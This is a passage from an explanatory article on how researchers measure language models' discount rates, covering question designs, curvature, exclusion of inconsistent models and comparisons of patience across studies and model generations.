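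One solution is to make the offers depend on the delay. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, set the later amount at

1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12)

where d is the number of months between the two payments and i is one of seven annual interest rates from 5 to 200 percent. For a one-month gap, the offers run from 1,004 to 1,095 tokens (the unit of payment in most of their questions). For a 36-month gap, they run from 1,157 to 27,000. Every delay therefore covers the same range of interest rates. The model in the example, which wants 60 percent more after a year, would fall between the offers at 50 and 75 percent. The limit is still there, though, and a model that demands more than 200 percent a year will never wait. Goli and Singh chose the range after finding that the human studies they reviewed all estimated discount rates below 100 percent.

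### Other ways to ask

A researcher can also fix the later sum and vary the immediate one, as *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) does. The table shows the main designs and the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a standard test for people that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

| Design | Sooner option | Later option | Date of later option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 1,000 dollars now | 500 to 30,000 dollars | 1 to 60 months |
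| Ross and colleagues | 0 to 1,000 dollars now | 1,000 dollars | 1 month to 50 years |
| Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in 1 month | 1,004 to 27,000 tokens | 2 to 37 months |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 13 to 20 cents in 1 week | 20 cents | 4 weeks |
| Monetary Choice Questionnaire | 11 to 80 dollars today | 25 to 85 dollars | 7 to 186 days |

When the later sum is fixed at 1,000 dollars, dividing the immediate amount at which the model switches by 1,000 gives a point on the discount curve. That amount lies between 0 and 1,000 dollars however steeply the model discounts, so the design of Ross and colleagues has no equivalent of the cap at 30. The design needs small steps near zero, because at k = 0.05 a month, 1,000 dollars due in 50 years is worth only 32 dollars today. It also cannot measure a preference for delay, because the immediate amount never exceeds the later one. Ross and colleagues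 asked each of 217 questions 100 times and estimated the uncertainty in k by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data. They fit only the hyperbola, so their k can't be used to tell whether an exponential would have fit better.

Fixing the later sum also avoids confounding its size with the delay. When the later sum varies, as it does for Mazeika and colleagues, a longer delay generally means a larger sum at the indifference point. People tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A language model with the same tendency could discount any given sum at a constant rate and still produce a curve that flattens with delay, which would look hyperbolic. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* varies payment size directly, crossing eight multiples and twelve delays with eight scales of payment for 768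 prompts.

Goli and Singh put the sooner payment a month away to keep present bias out of their results. With both payments delayed, β cancels out, so their questions can be used to estimate δ but not β. To estimate both, economists often use two price lists. A price list is a series of choices in which one amount changes step by step. Mazyaki and colleagues used one with eight questions. The first list offers a payment today or one in two months, and the second offers a payment in twelve months or one in fourteen. Suppose the sooner payment is 100 dollars, β is 0.7 and δ is 0.957 a month. The chooser then switches to the later payment when it reaches 156 dollars on the first list and 109 on the second. The second list gives δ, because 100/109 is δ², and dividing 109 by 156 gives β. An error in either switching amount changes the estimate of β. If the first amount is 10 percent too high,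 β comes out at about 0.64.

Mazyaki and colleagues used only one list, with one pair of dates. It gives the value of money in four weeks relative to money in one week, but a curve of any of the three shapes can match that single ratio. The list also stops at 13 cents, so a model that accepts the extra three-week wait only for a premium of more than 54 percent never switches.

The Monetary Choice Questionnaire needs only 27 questions because its designers chose each pair to test a particular value of k. A person with k = 0.00016 a day is indifferent between 34 dollars today and 35 in 186 days, while someone with k = 0.25 is indifferent between 20 dollars today and 55 in a week. The questions cover nine levels of k, each at three sizes of reward, and the score is the k consistent with the most answers. The model in the worked example has a k of about 0.0016 a day, which the questionnaire can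 only place between its levels at 0.0010 and 0.0025. The scoring assumes that discounting is hyperbolic, so it cannot test whether that is true. The questionnaire is also so widely published that a language model's training data may well include the items and their scoring.

All of these questions can feed a more efficient analysis that skips the separate indifference points. The researcher assumes a random utility model, in which noise affects each comparison of values, for example

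P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(D(t) × later amount − sooner amount)))

and looks for the values of k and λ that make the whole set of answers most probable. (This version is for an immediate sooner payment.) The parameter λ measures how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value. This method gives a margin of error for k, uses censored runs without any special treatment, and allows a comparison of exponential and hyperbolic curves on the raw answers. A further term can absorb a tendency to pick "A". If the model answers at random, λ comes out near zero and every value of k fits about equally well, so λ is worth reporting next to k. The main weakness is that the researcher has to assume a form for the noise, and a wrong assumption can bias k.

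### Money that loses value as it grows

Every calculation so far has assumed that 2,000 dollars is worth exactly twice as much as 1,000, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues do when they multiply the reward by a time weight. For most people, each additional dollar is worth less than the one before, which economists call curvature in the utility of money. This curvature raises the later sum a chooser needs to make up for the delay, and the experiment records the whole premium as discounting.

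Suppose the value of money is proportional to the square root of the amount. The model in the example is indifferent between 1,000 dollars now and 1,600 in a year, so D(12) × √1,600 = √1,000, which makes D(12) 0.79. The delay then reduces the value by 21 percent, but the standard method gives 37.5 percent. The true k would be 0.022 a month instead of 0.05.

Valuing money by its square root, or any other power, changes how steep an exponential discount curve looks but leaves it exponential. Other forms of curvature can change its shape. For example, a chooser that values x dollars at ln(1 + x/1,000) and discounts that value by a steady 20 percent a year needs 1,378 dollars after one year to match 1,000 dollars today. At a constant measured rate, it would need about 5,000 after five years, but it needs about 7,300. The measured discount rate rises with delay, the opposite of the hyperbolic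 pattern, even though the true rate is constant.

Some evidence suggests that language models' utility is curved. In a separate experiment on how models trade off quantities of different goods, including human lives and years of wellbeing, Mazeika and colleagues found that utility often closely followed the logarithm of the quantity. Those goods did not include money, so this is only weak evidence about how models value it. Researchers usually correct for curvature by estimating it from other questions, such as choices between a sure sum and a gamble that pays on the same day. Ross and colleagues fitted a curved value function to the gambling choices of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but their discounting formula, x/(1 + kd), is linear in money.

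### Why force a choice?

A forced choice ensures that every question produces a usable answer. Without it, chat models often don't choose. Goli and Singh note that GPT may respond that, as an AI language model, it has no preferences. To avoid this, they edit the conversation history so that, before each question, the model receives a transcript in which it has already agreed to be a survey participant and to pick option 1 or 2. They acknowledge that they are therefore measuring the distribution of choices given that the model has agreed to take part.

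Neutral answers would also be a problem because they would probably cluster around the indifference point, where data on how choices divide are most useful for the analysis. A third option such as "no preference" would record indifference directly, but a model trained to avoid claiming preferences might choose it for every question.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also use the format because they think it isolates preference from effort, attention and planning, and separates the reward from the delay. The format also ends in a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. This token gives them a fixed point, which a paragraph of advice would not, for lining up different prompts and patching the model. Patching means copying internal activity from one run into another to see whether the choice changes.

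Forced-choice questions give a model no direct way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express it anyway, by picking the same letter whichever order the options come in. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. They also show that, for a wide range of models, pooling the two orders makes fitted utilities better at predicting comparisons left out of the fit.

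The car example shows that a letter habit can coexist with an orderly preference, but the better predictions only support counting such answers as ties. We can't tell from them whether a model values the options equally or has failed to compare them, since both would produce the same letters. The difference matters for a discount curve because a chooser who multiplies dollars by D(t) is indifferent at exactly one amount. Suppose a model picks "A" in both orders for every offer from 1,250 to 5,000 dollars in a year, takes an immediate 1,000 dollars over any lower offer, and waits for any higher one. Pooling the two orders gives 50 percent across that whole range, and the logistic fit puts the indifference point at around 2,500 dollars. But the answers are compatible with any k from about 0.02 to 0.33 a month.

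Forcing a choice also rules out "it depends", which is often the best answer to a question about money now or later. The answer may depend on whether the person has debts, what interest their savings earn and how much they trust the payer. The Qwen3 steering prompts allow slightly freer answers, since they ask for a few words instead of a letter. But a reply such as "depends on your needs" can't be plotted on a discount curve unless the researcher decides which option to count it toward.

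Forcing a choice still seems better than allowing refusals for estimating a discount curve, provided that researchers also report what the format hides. They could report how often the answer followed the option's letter at each delay, how abruptly the model switched between the sooner and later rewards, and how often it declined to choose when the prompt allowed it to.

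## What happens when inconsistent models are excluded?

A model that answers at random has no discount curve, so researchers who compare several models have to decide what to do with the ones whose answers conflict. Some drop these models before drawing conclusions, while others report every model with a measure of its consistency. Dropping models can change the findings, because the models that remain may discount differently from the ones left out.

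### The rules in use

Mazeika and colleagues exclude from the main analysis of their discounting experiment any model whose answers "fail to produce consistent discount curves". They do not define "consistent" or say how many models they exclude, either in the main text or in the appendices. An appendix lists 33 chat models that took part in most of the paper's experiments, but not which of them answered the discounting questions. The researchers do state a cutoff for another experiment in the paper, on how models trade off different goods. They fit a logarithmic curve to the utilities for each good and remove the good if the curve's mean squared error is above 0.05.

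Ross and colleagues gave nine models a competence test and fitted discount curves only to the three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. To pass, a model had to place a lower value on 1,000 dollars as the delay grew. For example, a model failed if it treated 1,000 dollars in 20 years as equal to 50 dollars now, but 1,000 dollars in 50 years as equal to 100 dollars now. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B failed this condition. A model also had to prefer some money to none, whatever the delay. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models failed this second condition because they sometimes took zero dollars now over money later.

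Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, use no cutoff to exclude models. They asked 16 models to choose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For each model, they report the annual interest rate that best fits its choices. Alongside it, they give a reliability score, which measures how closely the choices follow that rate, and a competency score, which measures the model's accuracy when the prompt states the rate to apply. They consider high scores on both necessary for the rate to be meaningful, but they still publish the rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the lowest reliability score (0.75, where random choices would score 0.5). They also argue that the competence test of Ross and colleagues is closer to a test of reliability, since it checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether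 the model can do the calculation.

### The case for dropping a model

The main reason to exclude a model is that a curve fitted to random answers can pass for a real one. Suppose a model tosses a coin when offered 1,000 dollars now or a larger or smaller sum in a year, and happens to give these answers:

| Offer in 12 months (dollars) | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
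| Later choices out of 20 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

*Invented data for illustration.*

The best-fitting logistic curve for the coin-tosser puts the indifference point just under 1,500 dollars, which implies a k of about 0.04 a month. The orderly model in the earlier worked example had an indifference point of 1,600 dollars and a k of 0.05, so the two look alike if a researcher reports only k. But the slope of the logistic curve is about 5 for the orderly model and 0.26 for the coin-tosser, and chance could easily produce a slope of 0.26 from 120 tosses.

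If a model that answers at random stays in the sample, its discount rate, k, is averaged with those of the other models. It would also distort a comparison of curve shapes, because its indifference points would jump around from one delay to the next. A hyperbola would fit them badly, and a reader might conclude that the model discounts in some other way.

Passing a test doesn't guarantee a good fit either. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro all count as competent, but Ross and colleagues report that the hyperbola explains 99 percent of the variation in the amounts at which GPT-4 switched, 97 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 57 percent for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

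### Models that never switch

A model can also lack an indifference point because its answers are too uniform. The table shows five patterns that a researcher might see after asking a model to choose between $1,000 now and a larger amount in a year. The larger amounts are $1,100, $1,250, $1,500, $2,000 and $3,000, and the model answers each question 20 times.

| Later choices, from smallest to largest offer | Pattern | Indifference point |
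|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 12, 19, 20 | Switches once | Between 1,250 and 1,500 dollars |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Always takes the money now | Above 3,000 dollars |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Always waits | Below 1,100 dollars |
| 11, 9, 10, 8, 11 | Ignores the amount | None |
| 0, 20, 1, 19, 0 | Repeats its answers, but they conflict across amounts | None |

*Invented data for illustration.*

Only the last two models are inconsistent. The models that always take the money now or always wait have given censored responses and may have consistent preferences. A rule that requires a switching point would exclude all four.

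Excluding inconsistent models can badly distort a result. Suppose ten models choose between 1,000 dollars now and a larger amount in a year, up to 3,000 dollars. Five always take the money now, and five switch to waiting at about 1,200 dollars, which is a discount rate of 20 percent a year. If the researcher drops the first five for having no switching point, the reported discount rate for language models will be 20 percent a year. But those five turned down 3,000 dollars, so if they are responding to the amounts, their rates are above 200 percent and the average over all ten is at least 110 percent, with no known upper limit. At an offer of 1,500 dollars, all the remaining models wait, compared with only half of the original ten.

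The researcher could instead report the share of models that wait at each offer, which is zero at 1,100 dollars and half at every offer from 1,250 to 3,000. This uses all ten models without guessing about the five that never switched. If each model must have a single figure, those five can correctly be recorded as "above 200 percent."

It matters, though, whether a model that always takes the money now is very impatient or just ignoring the amounts. The zero-dollar offers used by Ross and colleagues help distinguish the two. Even an extremely impatient chooser should prefer 1,000 dollars next month to nothing today, so a model that chooses nothing today is probably not comparing values. This evidence is weaker at long delays, because a chooser might reasonably place no value on money due in 50 years and so be indifferent between that and zero dollars now. Mazeika and colleagues' experiment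 includes later offers below 1,000 dollars, which provide a similar check on models that always wait.

A reliability score may not reveal a censored response. In Fish and colleagues' one-year questions, the largest offer is 120 dollars, and the highest interest rate they try to fit is 20 percent. A model that took the 100 dollars every time would match a 20 percent rate perfectly at that delay and get a reliability score of 1, even if its true rate were 300 percent. This probably has little effect on their overall results, since the highest rate they report for any model is 11.4 percent.

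### Who is left

The three models that passed Ross and colleagues' test were all proprietary models from OpenAI and Google. All four open-weight models failed. The researchers ran those four in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits, so the failures could be due to the compression, the models' size or their training. The paper's conclusion that language models discount more steeply than people is therefore based on a third of the models tested, none of them open-weight.

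The test's first condition would exclude a model whose valuations rose with delay, and it would also exclude a perfectly patient model if "decreasing" means strictly decreasing. It is therefore uninformative that the remaining models all prefer money sooner.

Exclusion can also create a false trend. Suppose half of the small models and half of the large ones discount at 10 percent a year, and the rest at 60 percent, so patience is unrelated to size. If the small models that discount at 60 percent answer erratically and fail the consistency test, while all the others pass, the remaining small models average 10 percent and the large ones 35 percent. Larger models then appear less patient. This happens only if the chance of passing depends on the discount rate, and does so differently for small and large models. Removing small models at random would make the comparison noisier but would not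 bias it.

Mazeika and colleagues report a trend of this general kind, in which the hyperbola fits better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In other experiments, they found that less capable models have less coherent preferences, so most of the models they dropped probably had low MMLU scores. The hyperbola would probably also have fit those models worst, so including them might have made the trend stronger.

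The treatment of censored responses is more worrying because it could favor one curve over the other. With offers of at most 30 times the immediate sum and delays of up to 60 months, a hyperbolic chooser has an indifference point within range at every delay if its k is below about 0.48 a month. An exponential chooser does only if its rate is below about 5.7 percent a month. If the researchers required an indifference point at every delay, they would have dropped many steep exponential choosers while keeping hyperbolic ones that start out just as steep. The remaining models would look more hyperbolic than the full group. This could produce a trend with capability if the exponential choosers were mostly among the more capable models. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out without knowing the exclusion criterion and which models failed it.

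### Where to put the cutoff

A researcher who excludes models also has to decide how much inconsistency to allow. Ross and colleagues pass a model on two other games in the same paper, one about dividing money and one about gambling, if more than 80 percent of its responses are valid. They give no equivalent figure for the time questions.

If a single reversal is enough to fail, the result depends partly on how many delays the researcher tests. Seven delays give six neighboring pairs. If an orderly but slightly noisy model has a 5 percent chance of reversing each pair, independently of the others, it will fail about 26 percent of the time. With thirteen delays, it will fail about 46 percent of the time, so an experiment with more delays would exclude more models even if their preferences were the same.

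Fish and colleagues publish every model's rate and reliability score, so anyone can calculate how a reliability cutoff would have changed their results.

| Minimum reliability score | Models left | Average annual rate | Highest annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.80 | 15 | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.85 | 12 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

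*Calculated from the published scores of Fish and colleagues.*

A cutoff of 0.80 has little effect, but a cutoff of 0.90 lowers the average by almost a quarter. Raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.85 removes the two least patient models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which eliminates most of the spread between models. A strict cutoff would also be more likely to exclude older models, since newer models tend to be more reliable.

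A reliability cutoff can remove a model for the wrong reason. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 0.84 overall but at least 0.89 at each delay taken separately. Fish and colleagues attribute the lower overall score partly to greater impatience over one month than over longer periods, and suggest that the model may be allowing for the cost of switching to the later payment. Their score measures distance from a single constant discount rate, so a hyperbolic chooser that never contradicted itself would lose points when the four delays are combined, just because its rate falls with delay. Excluding models below 0.85 before testing whether the rest discount at a constant rate would therefore remove some of the evidence against constant discounting.

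### People who switch more than once

The same problem occurs in experiments with people when someone working down a price list switches to the later payment and then switches back. Some economists drop these participants. Others keep them and estimate both how often people make mistakes and how steeply they discount. Asking only for the point at which the person would switch prevents the problem.

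Mazyaki and colleagues used that last format with language models. It hides inconsistency but doesn't remove it. Each of DeepSeek's answers looked consistent on its own, and the conflict between its answers appeared only when it answered a second time.

Dropping multiple switchers biases an estimate if they discount differently from everyone else, which is hard to determine from conflicting answers. Some of them may not be careless. Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people repeatedly and found systematic changes in how they discounted, which suggests that time preferences may shift over fairly short periods. A researcher who excluded people for contradicting their earlier answers would lose some whose preferences had changed.

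Researchers have less excuse for excluding language models on little evidence than for excluding people. A person might make one slip on a list of 20 questions, and the researcher usually can't repeat the question a hundred times to check, but can easily do so with a model. Samples of models are also small and aren't random draws from a larger population. Dropping 20 people out of 200 may leave a similar group, but the six models that Ross and colleagues dropped included every open-weight model they had.

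### Keeping every model in the results

The simplest alternative to exclusion is to publish the raw choices of every model, including the ones that fail. For each delay and amount, researchers would report how many times the model chose the sooner and later options, with separate counts for each order of the options, because pooling the orders makes a model that always picks "A" seem to choose at random. With these counts, other researchers can apply their own cutoff or none.

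A second approach is to estimate the noise instead of setting a limit on it. In the main part of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues fit a random utility model to the preferences of 23 language models and treat poor fit as a finding about the language model. The same method works for discounting. In the coin-toss example above, the slope of 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.25, and the answers are statistically compatible with an indifference point at any amount. A researcher who weights each model by the precision of its estimate would give this one almost no influence on the average, without having to declare it incompetent, and would still give some weight to a model with somewhat noisy answers.

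If more precise models are also more patient, as the scores reported by Fish and colleagues suggest, weighting by precision will bias the average toward patience, just as a strict cutoff does. It is safer to report each model's estimate with its margin of error, and to give averages both with and without weights.

Random utility models also assume that errors are random and become less common as the difference in value grows. That assumption fails for a language model that reliably accepts 1,250 dollars in a year but reliably turns down 1,500, or one that takes zero dollars today over 1,000 next month. Fitting a noise term to those answers would misrepresent them as noisy discounting. For these language models, researchers can report the conflicting choices instead of a discount rate.

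## How patient are language models, by the measurements so far?

Models tested in 2023 and early 2024 required far more money for waiting than people did in the studies chosen for comparison. Most models tested since then require much less, often an extra 4 to 7 percent a year. The table gives each main estimate as the amount due in a year that a model values the same as 100 dollars now. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) asked seven models to fill in the later amount, using questions from a survey of people in 53 countries.

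| Study | Models | Question design | Amounts and delays | Reported rate | Equal to 100 dollars now, in a year | People, in the same unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4 | Forced choice | 1,000 tokens in 1 month, or 1,004 to 27,000 in 2 to 37 months | 172 to 221% a year | 272 to 321 | 104 to 130 |
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, reasoning first | Same | Same | 121 to 147% a year | 221 to 247 | 104 to 130 |
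| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | Forced choice | 0 to 1,000 dollars now, or 1,000 in 1 month to 50 years | k shown only in a graph | Not stated | Less than the models |
| Erdem and Ashok | Five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 | Fill in the amount | 100 dollars now, or X in 1 or 10 years | 0 to 10% for the first year | 100 to 110 | About 200 |
| Fish and colleagues | 16 models released May 2024 to November 2025 | Forced choice for a user | 100 dollars now, or 100.10 to 250 in 1 month to 5 years | 3.8 to 11.4% a year | 104 to 112 | No comparison |
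| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Several, including Claude and Gemini models | Monetary Choice Questionnaire | 11 to 80 dollars today, or 25 to 85 in 7 to 186 days | k = 0.0016 to 0.0025 a day | 158 to 191 | 575 |

*Dollar amounts are conversions where a study gives only a rate. The GPT-4 rows span the 95 percent confidence intervals for two groups of languages.*

### Putting the rates in one unit

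A chooser with a yearly discount rate of i values 100 dollars now as much as 100 × (1 + i) dollars in a year. The questionnaire gives a hyperbolic discount rate k per day, so the equivalent amount in a year is 100 × (1 + 365k) dollars. This is 158 dollars for k = 0.0016 and 575 dollars for the human control group's k of 0.013.

The questionnaire's longest delay is only 186 days, and at that delay the same two scores give 130 dollars for the model and 342 for the control group. The one-year figures assume that the hyperbola continues beyond that point. An exponential curve through the same 186-day points would give 167 dollars for the model at one year and about 1,100 for the control group, so the choice of curve greatly affects the human figure but barely changes the model's.

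The questionnaire also only places a respondent between two of its levels, so for a model with a score of 0.0016, the smallest payment it would choose to wait a year for could be anywhere from 137 to 191 dollars.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that language models discount three to eight times less steeply than people. The low end of that range comes from a k of 0.0041, which they got when the prompt told the model to answer as a heroin user. With the default prompts, the models discount five to eight times less steeply.

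### The impatient models of 2023 and 2024

Goli and Singh questioned a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 in 22 languages. GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 percent of the time, and this share was almost the same whether waiting earned 5 percent a year or 200 percent. It changed only with the delay. When both payments fell on the same date, the model's choices did depend on the amounts, so it could distinguish the larger sum from the smaller one. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the chooser compares dates first and uses the amounts only to break a tie. The term does not fit exactly, because a strictly lexicographic chooser who prefers earlier money would never take the later payment. No discount rate can describe such answers, and Goli and Singh didn't estimate one.

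GPT-4 took the later payment even less often, 16 percent of the time, but it did so more often as the interest rose, which made it possible to fit a discount rate. Measuring patience by counting later choices would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, or at least ranked a model with no discount rate above one that has one.

The fitted discount rates for GPT-4 are close to 200 percent a year, the highest return that any offer paid for waiting, so they depend on the pattern of the model's occasional choices of the later payment and on the assumed form of the noise. We can conclude that GPT-4's rate was far above 100 percent in this format, but not that it was 172 percent rather than 221.

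Goli and Singh used many languages because some economists have linked grammar to saving. German and Mandarin speakers can describe the future in the present tense ("I go to the cinema tomorrow"), and speakers of such languages tend to save more. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with a rate of 172 to 195 percent in ten such languages and 195 to 221 percent in the other twelve. When the model reasoned first, the intervals overlapped, at 121 to 137 and 130 to 147 percent. Individual languages differed much more than the two groups did. GPT-4 chose the later payment 29 percent of the time in Malay and 5 percent in Russian, and the ranking of the languages changed considerably with the model and the method.

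Asking GPT-4 to think step by step before choosing made a bigger difference than grammar did. It chose the later reward 34.5 percent of the time, up from 16 percent, and became more sensitive to the interest offered. Its discount rates were still several times higher than those in the human studies that Goli and Singh cite.

The unusual currency was not the main cause. When the questions were in English and used US dollars, GPT-4's rate was 119 percent, compared with 4 to 30 percent in two studies of people. When they were in Danish and used Danish kroner, its rate was 129 percent, compared with 25 and 28 percent in two experiments in Denmark.

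Ross and colleagues also found the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 less patient than people, along with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They adapted the design of a 1991 experiment by Rachlin and colleagues and took their human figures from it. Two quite different sets of questions gave the same result for this version of GPT-4, so its impatience was probably not a quirk of either set. Ross and colleagues also asked for the answer before the reason, so GPT-4 could not benefit from writing out its reasoning first.

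### Lower rates in newer models

Erdem and Ashok asked language models what amount in one year, and what amount in ten, would be as attractive as 100 dollars now. They ran 100 separate sessions per model and took the median answer. The medians ranged from 100 to 110 dollars for one year and from 150 to 310 for ten, and the ten-year amounts imply a return of 4 to 12 percent a year. In the combined data for countries and models, the median was 200 dollars for one year and 1,000 for ten. Including the models can only have lowered these medians or left them unchanged, so people in a typical country wanted at least that much.

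From the one-year amount X and the ten-year amount Y, Erdem and Ashok calculate the two parameters of the quasi-hyperbolic curve:

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX)

They report a δ above 1 for four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1), which would mean that money gains value the later it arrives, and take this as a sign of incoherent reasoning. But the formula gives a δ above 1 only if Y is smaller than X, and in their table the smallest Y is 150 and the largest X is 110. The highest δ those medians allow is 0.97. The four values may come from a calculation error or from combining the sessions in some other way, and they are not good evidence that any model prefers delay.

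The β of 1.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash fits the published medians, since the formula gives that value when X is 100 and Y is about 300. Those answers imply no extra money for waiting one year but triple the money for waiting ten. The discount rate therefore starts at zero and then rises, although Erdem and Ashok describe this as overweighting the future.

The survey's one forced choice about time, between 3,400 dollars this month and 3,800 next month, is better evidence of incoherence. The seven median answers split five to two, so at least two models took the 3,400. But when asked to name an amount, no model wanted more than 110 dollars in a year in place of 100 now. Even if that whole year's discount applied in the first month, the 3,800 would be worth about 3,455 dollars today, which is more than the 3,400 those models chose.

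Fish and colleagues give a separate rate for each model and delay.

| Model | Overall | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| o4-mini | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
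| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4 | 12.4 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3 | 24.8 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 12.6 |

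*Implied annual interest rates in percent.*

Fourteen of the 16 overall rates are between 3.8 and 7.5 percent. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have lower rates than their predecessors, but Google's do not follow this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest Google model here, has twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The ranking depends on the delay. GPT-4o is slightly less patient than Claude 3.5 Sonnet over one month and much more patient over one year. Annual rates also make small sums look dramatic. The 24.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview means that it wanted about 2.10 dollars extra to wait a month for 100 dollars, while o4-mini wanted about 26 cents. (The 24.8 percent is above the paper's stated limit of 20 percent for fitted rates, so the one-month fit presumably used a wider range.)

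### Patient compared with whom?

GPT-4 can look impatient, typical or patient, depending on which people it is compared with. Its rate of 119 percent in dollars means that it chose as if 219 dollars in a year were worth 100 now. That is very impatient next to the Danish participants, who wanted 125 to 128 dollars. It is close to the median of about 200 in Erdem and Ashok's data, and patient next to the questionnaire's control group, at 575.

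The questionnaire results have the same problem in reverse. A model that accepts the later payment only at 158 dollars or more is much more patient than the control group. But the one-year questions of Fish and colleagues offer at most 120 dollars, so this model would choose the 100 dollars every time and look like the least patient model in the study.

Human discount rates are a poor standard for other reasons too. *Why wait?* (2026), which looks for common rules behind waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, lists as open problems that measured rates are hard to pin down and only weakly predict behavior outside the laboratory. The risk of dying before the reward arrives would justify rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as those observed in people and animals. Comparing a model's rate with a human one therefore does not by itself show whether the model discounts correctly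 or is too patient.

In three of the five studies, people and models answered nearly the same questions, which makes the comparisons more informative. The models were less patient than people in the earliest of these, by Ross and colleagues, but more patient in the two later ones, by Erdem and Ashok and by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. This is evidence that newer generations of models are more patient than older ones, although each study used a different group of people.

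### Do the recent studies agree?

Two of the studies give similar results. The one-year amounts in Erdem and Ashok are 100 to 110 dollars, and the one-year rates in Fish and colleagues imply 103 to 113 dollars. Both studies tested GPT-4o and found low rates, though one asked it to name an amount and the other asked it to choose between options.

The questionnaire scores are much higher than the rates in the table above. The smallest premium in the questionnaire is $1 on $34 for waiting 186 days, or about 5.7 percent a year. Half of the models in the table have overall rates below that, so if they answered the questionnaire the same way, they would choose the later payment in all 27 questions. Their k would then be about 0.00016, the bottom of the scale and a tenth of the lowest score that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report.

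The range of amounts offered can't explain this gap. A chooser with k = 0.0016 would need about 104.90 dollars in a month to give up 100 dollars today, which is just within the range of one-month offers that Fish and colleagues used. Even their least patient model accepted 102.10. The two studies may have tested different models, and the questionnaire uses smaller sums, which people discount more steeply.

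The models may also have answered the questionnaire inconsistently. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models' choices did not follow a discounting pattern, and the later rewards were about 25, 55 and 85 dollars, close to those in the questionnaire. The questionnaire would assign a k even to inconsistent answers. Counting how many of the 27 answers each k explains would show whether the scores are meaningful.

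### Why might newer models be more patient?

Better arithmetic may explain why newer models seem more patient than the 2023 models. A model has to compound the interest to see that receiving 1,059 tokens a month later instead of 1,000 is a 100 percent annual return, and GPT-4 may have done this badly when it could answer only "1" or "2". All 15 models that took the competency test of Fish and colleagues were at least 94 percent accurate at applying a stated rate. Among these models, though, arithmetic does not determine patience. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both score 1.00 on the test, but their discount rates are 3.8 and 11.3 percent. Neither of the early studies included a comparable test, so we don't know whether poor arithmetic made the 2023 models impatient.

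Reasoning before answering has had mixed effects on models' patience. It lowered GPT-4's rate by roughly a third. In the questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that it increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters and made one with 8 billion unexpectedly patient. Besides improving arithmetic, reasoning first puts considerations such as risk and urgent needs into the text before the choice, which Goli and Singh compare to priming in people. Reasoning can't fully explain the differences between models, since GPT-4's rate was above 120 percent a year even with step-by-step reasoning, while the rate for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was 4.1 percent when it was asked to explain its choice.

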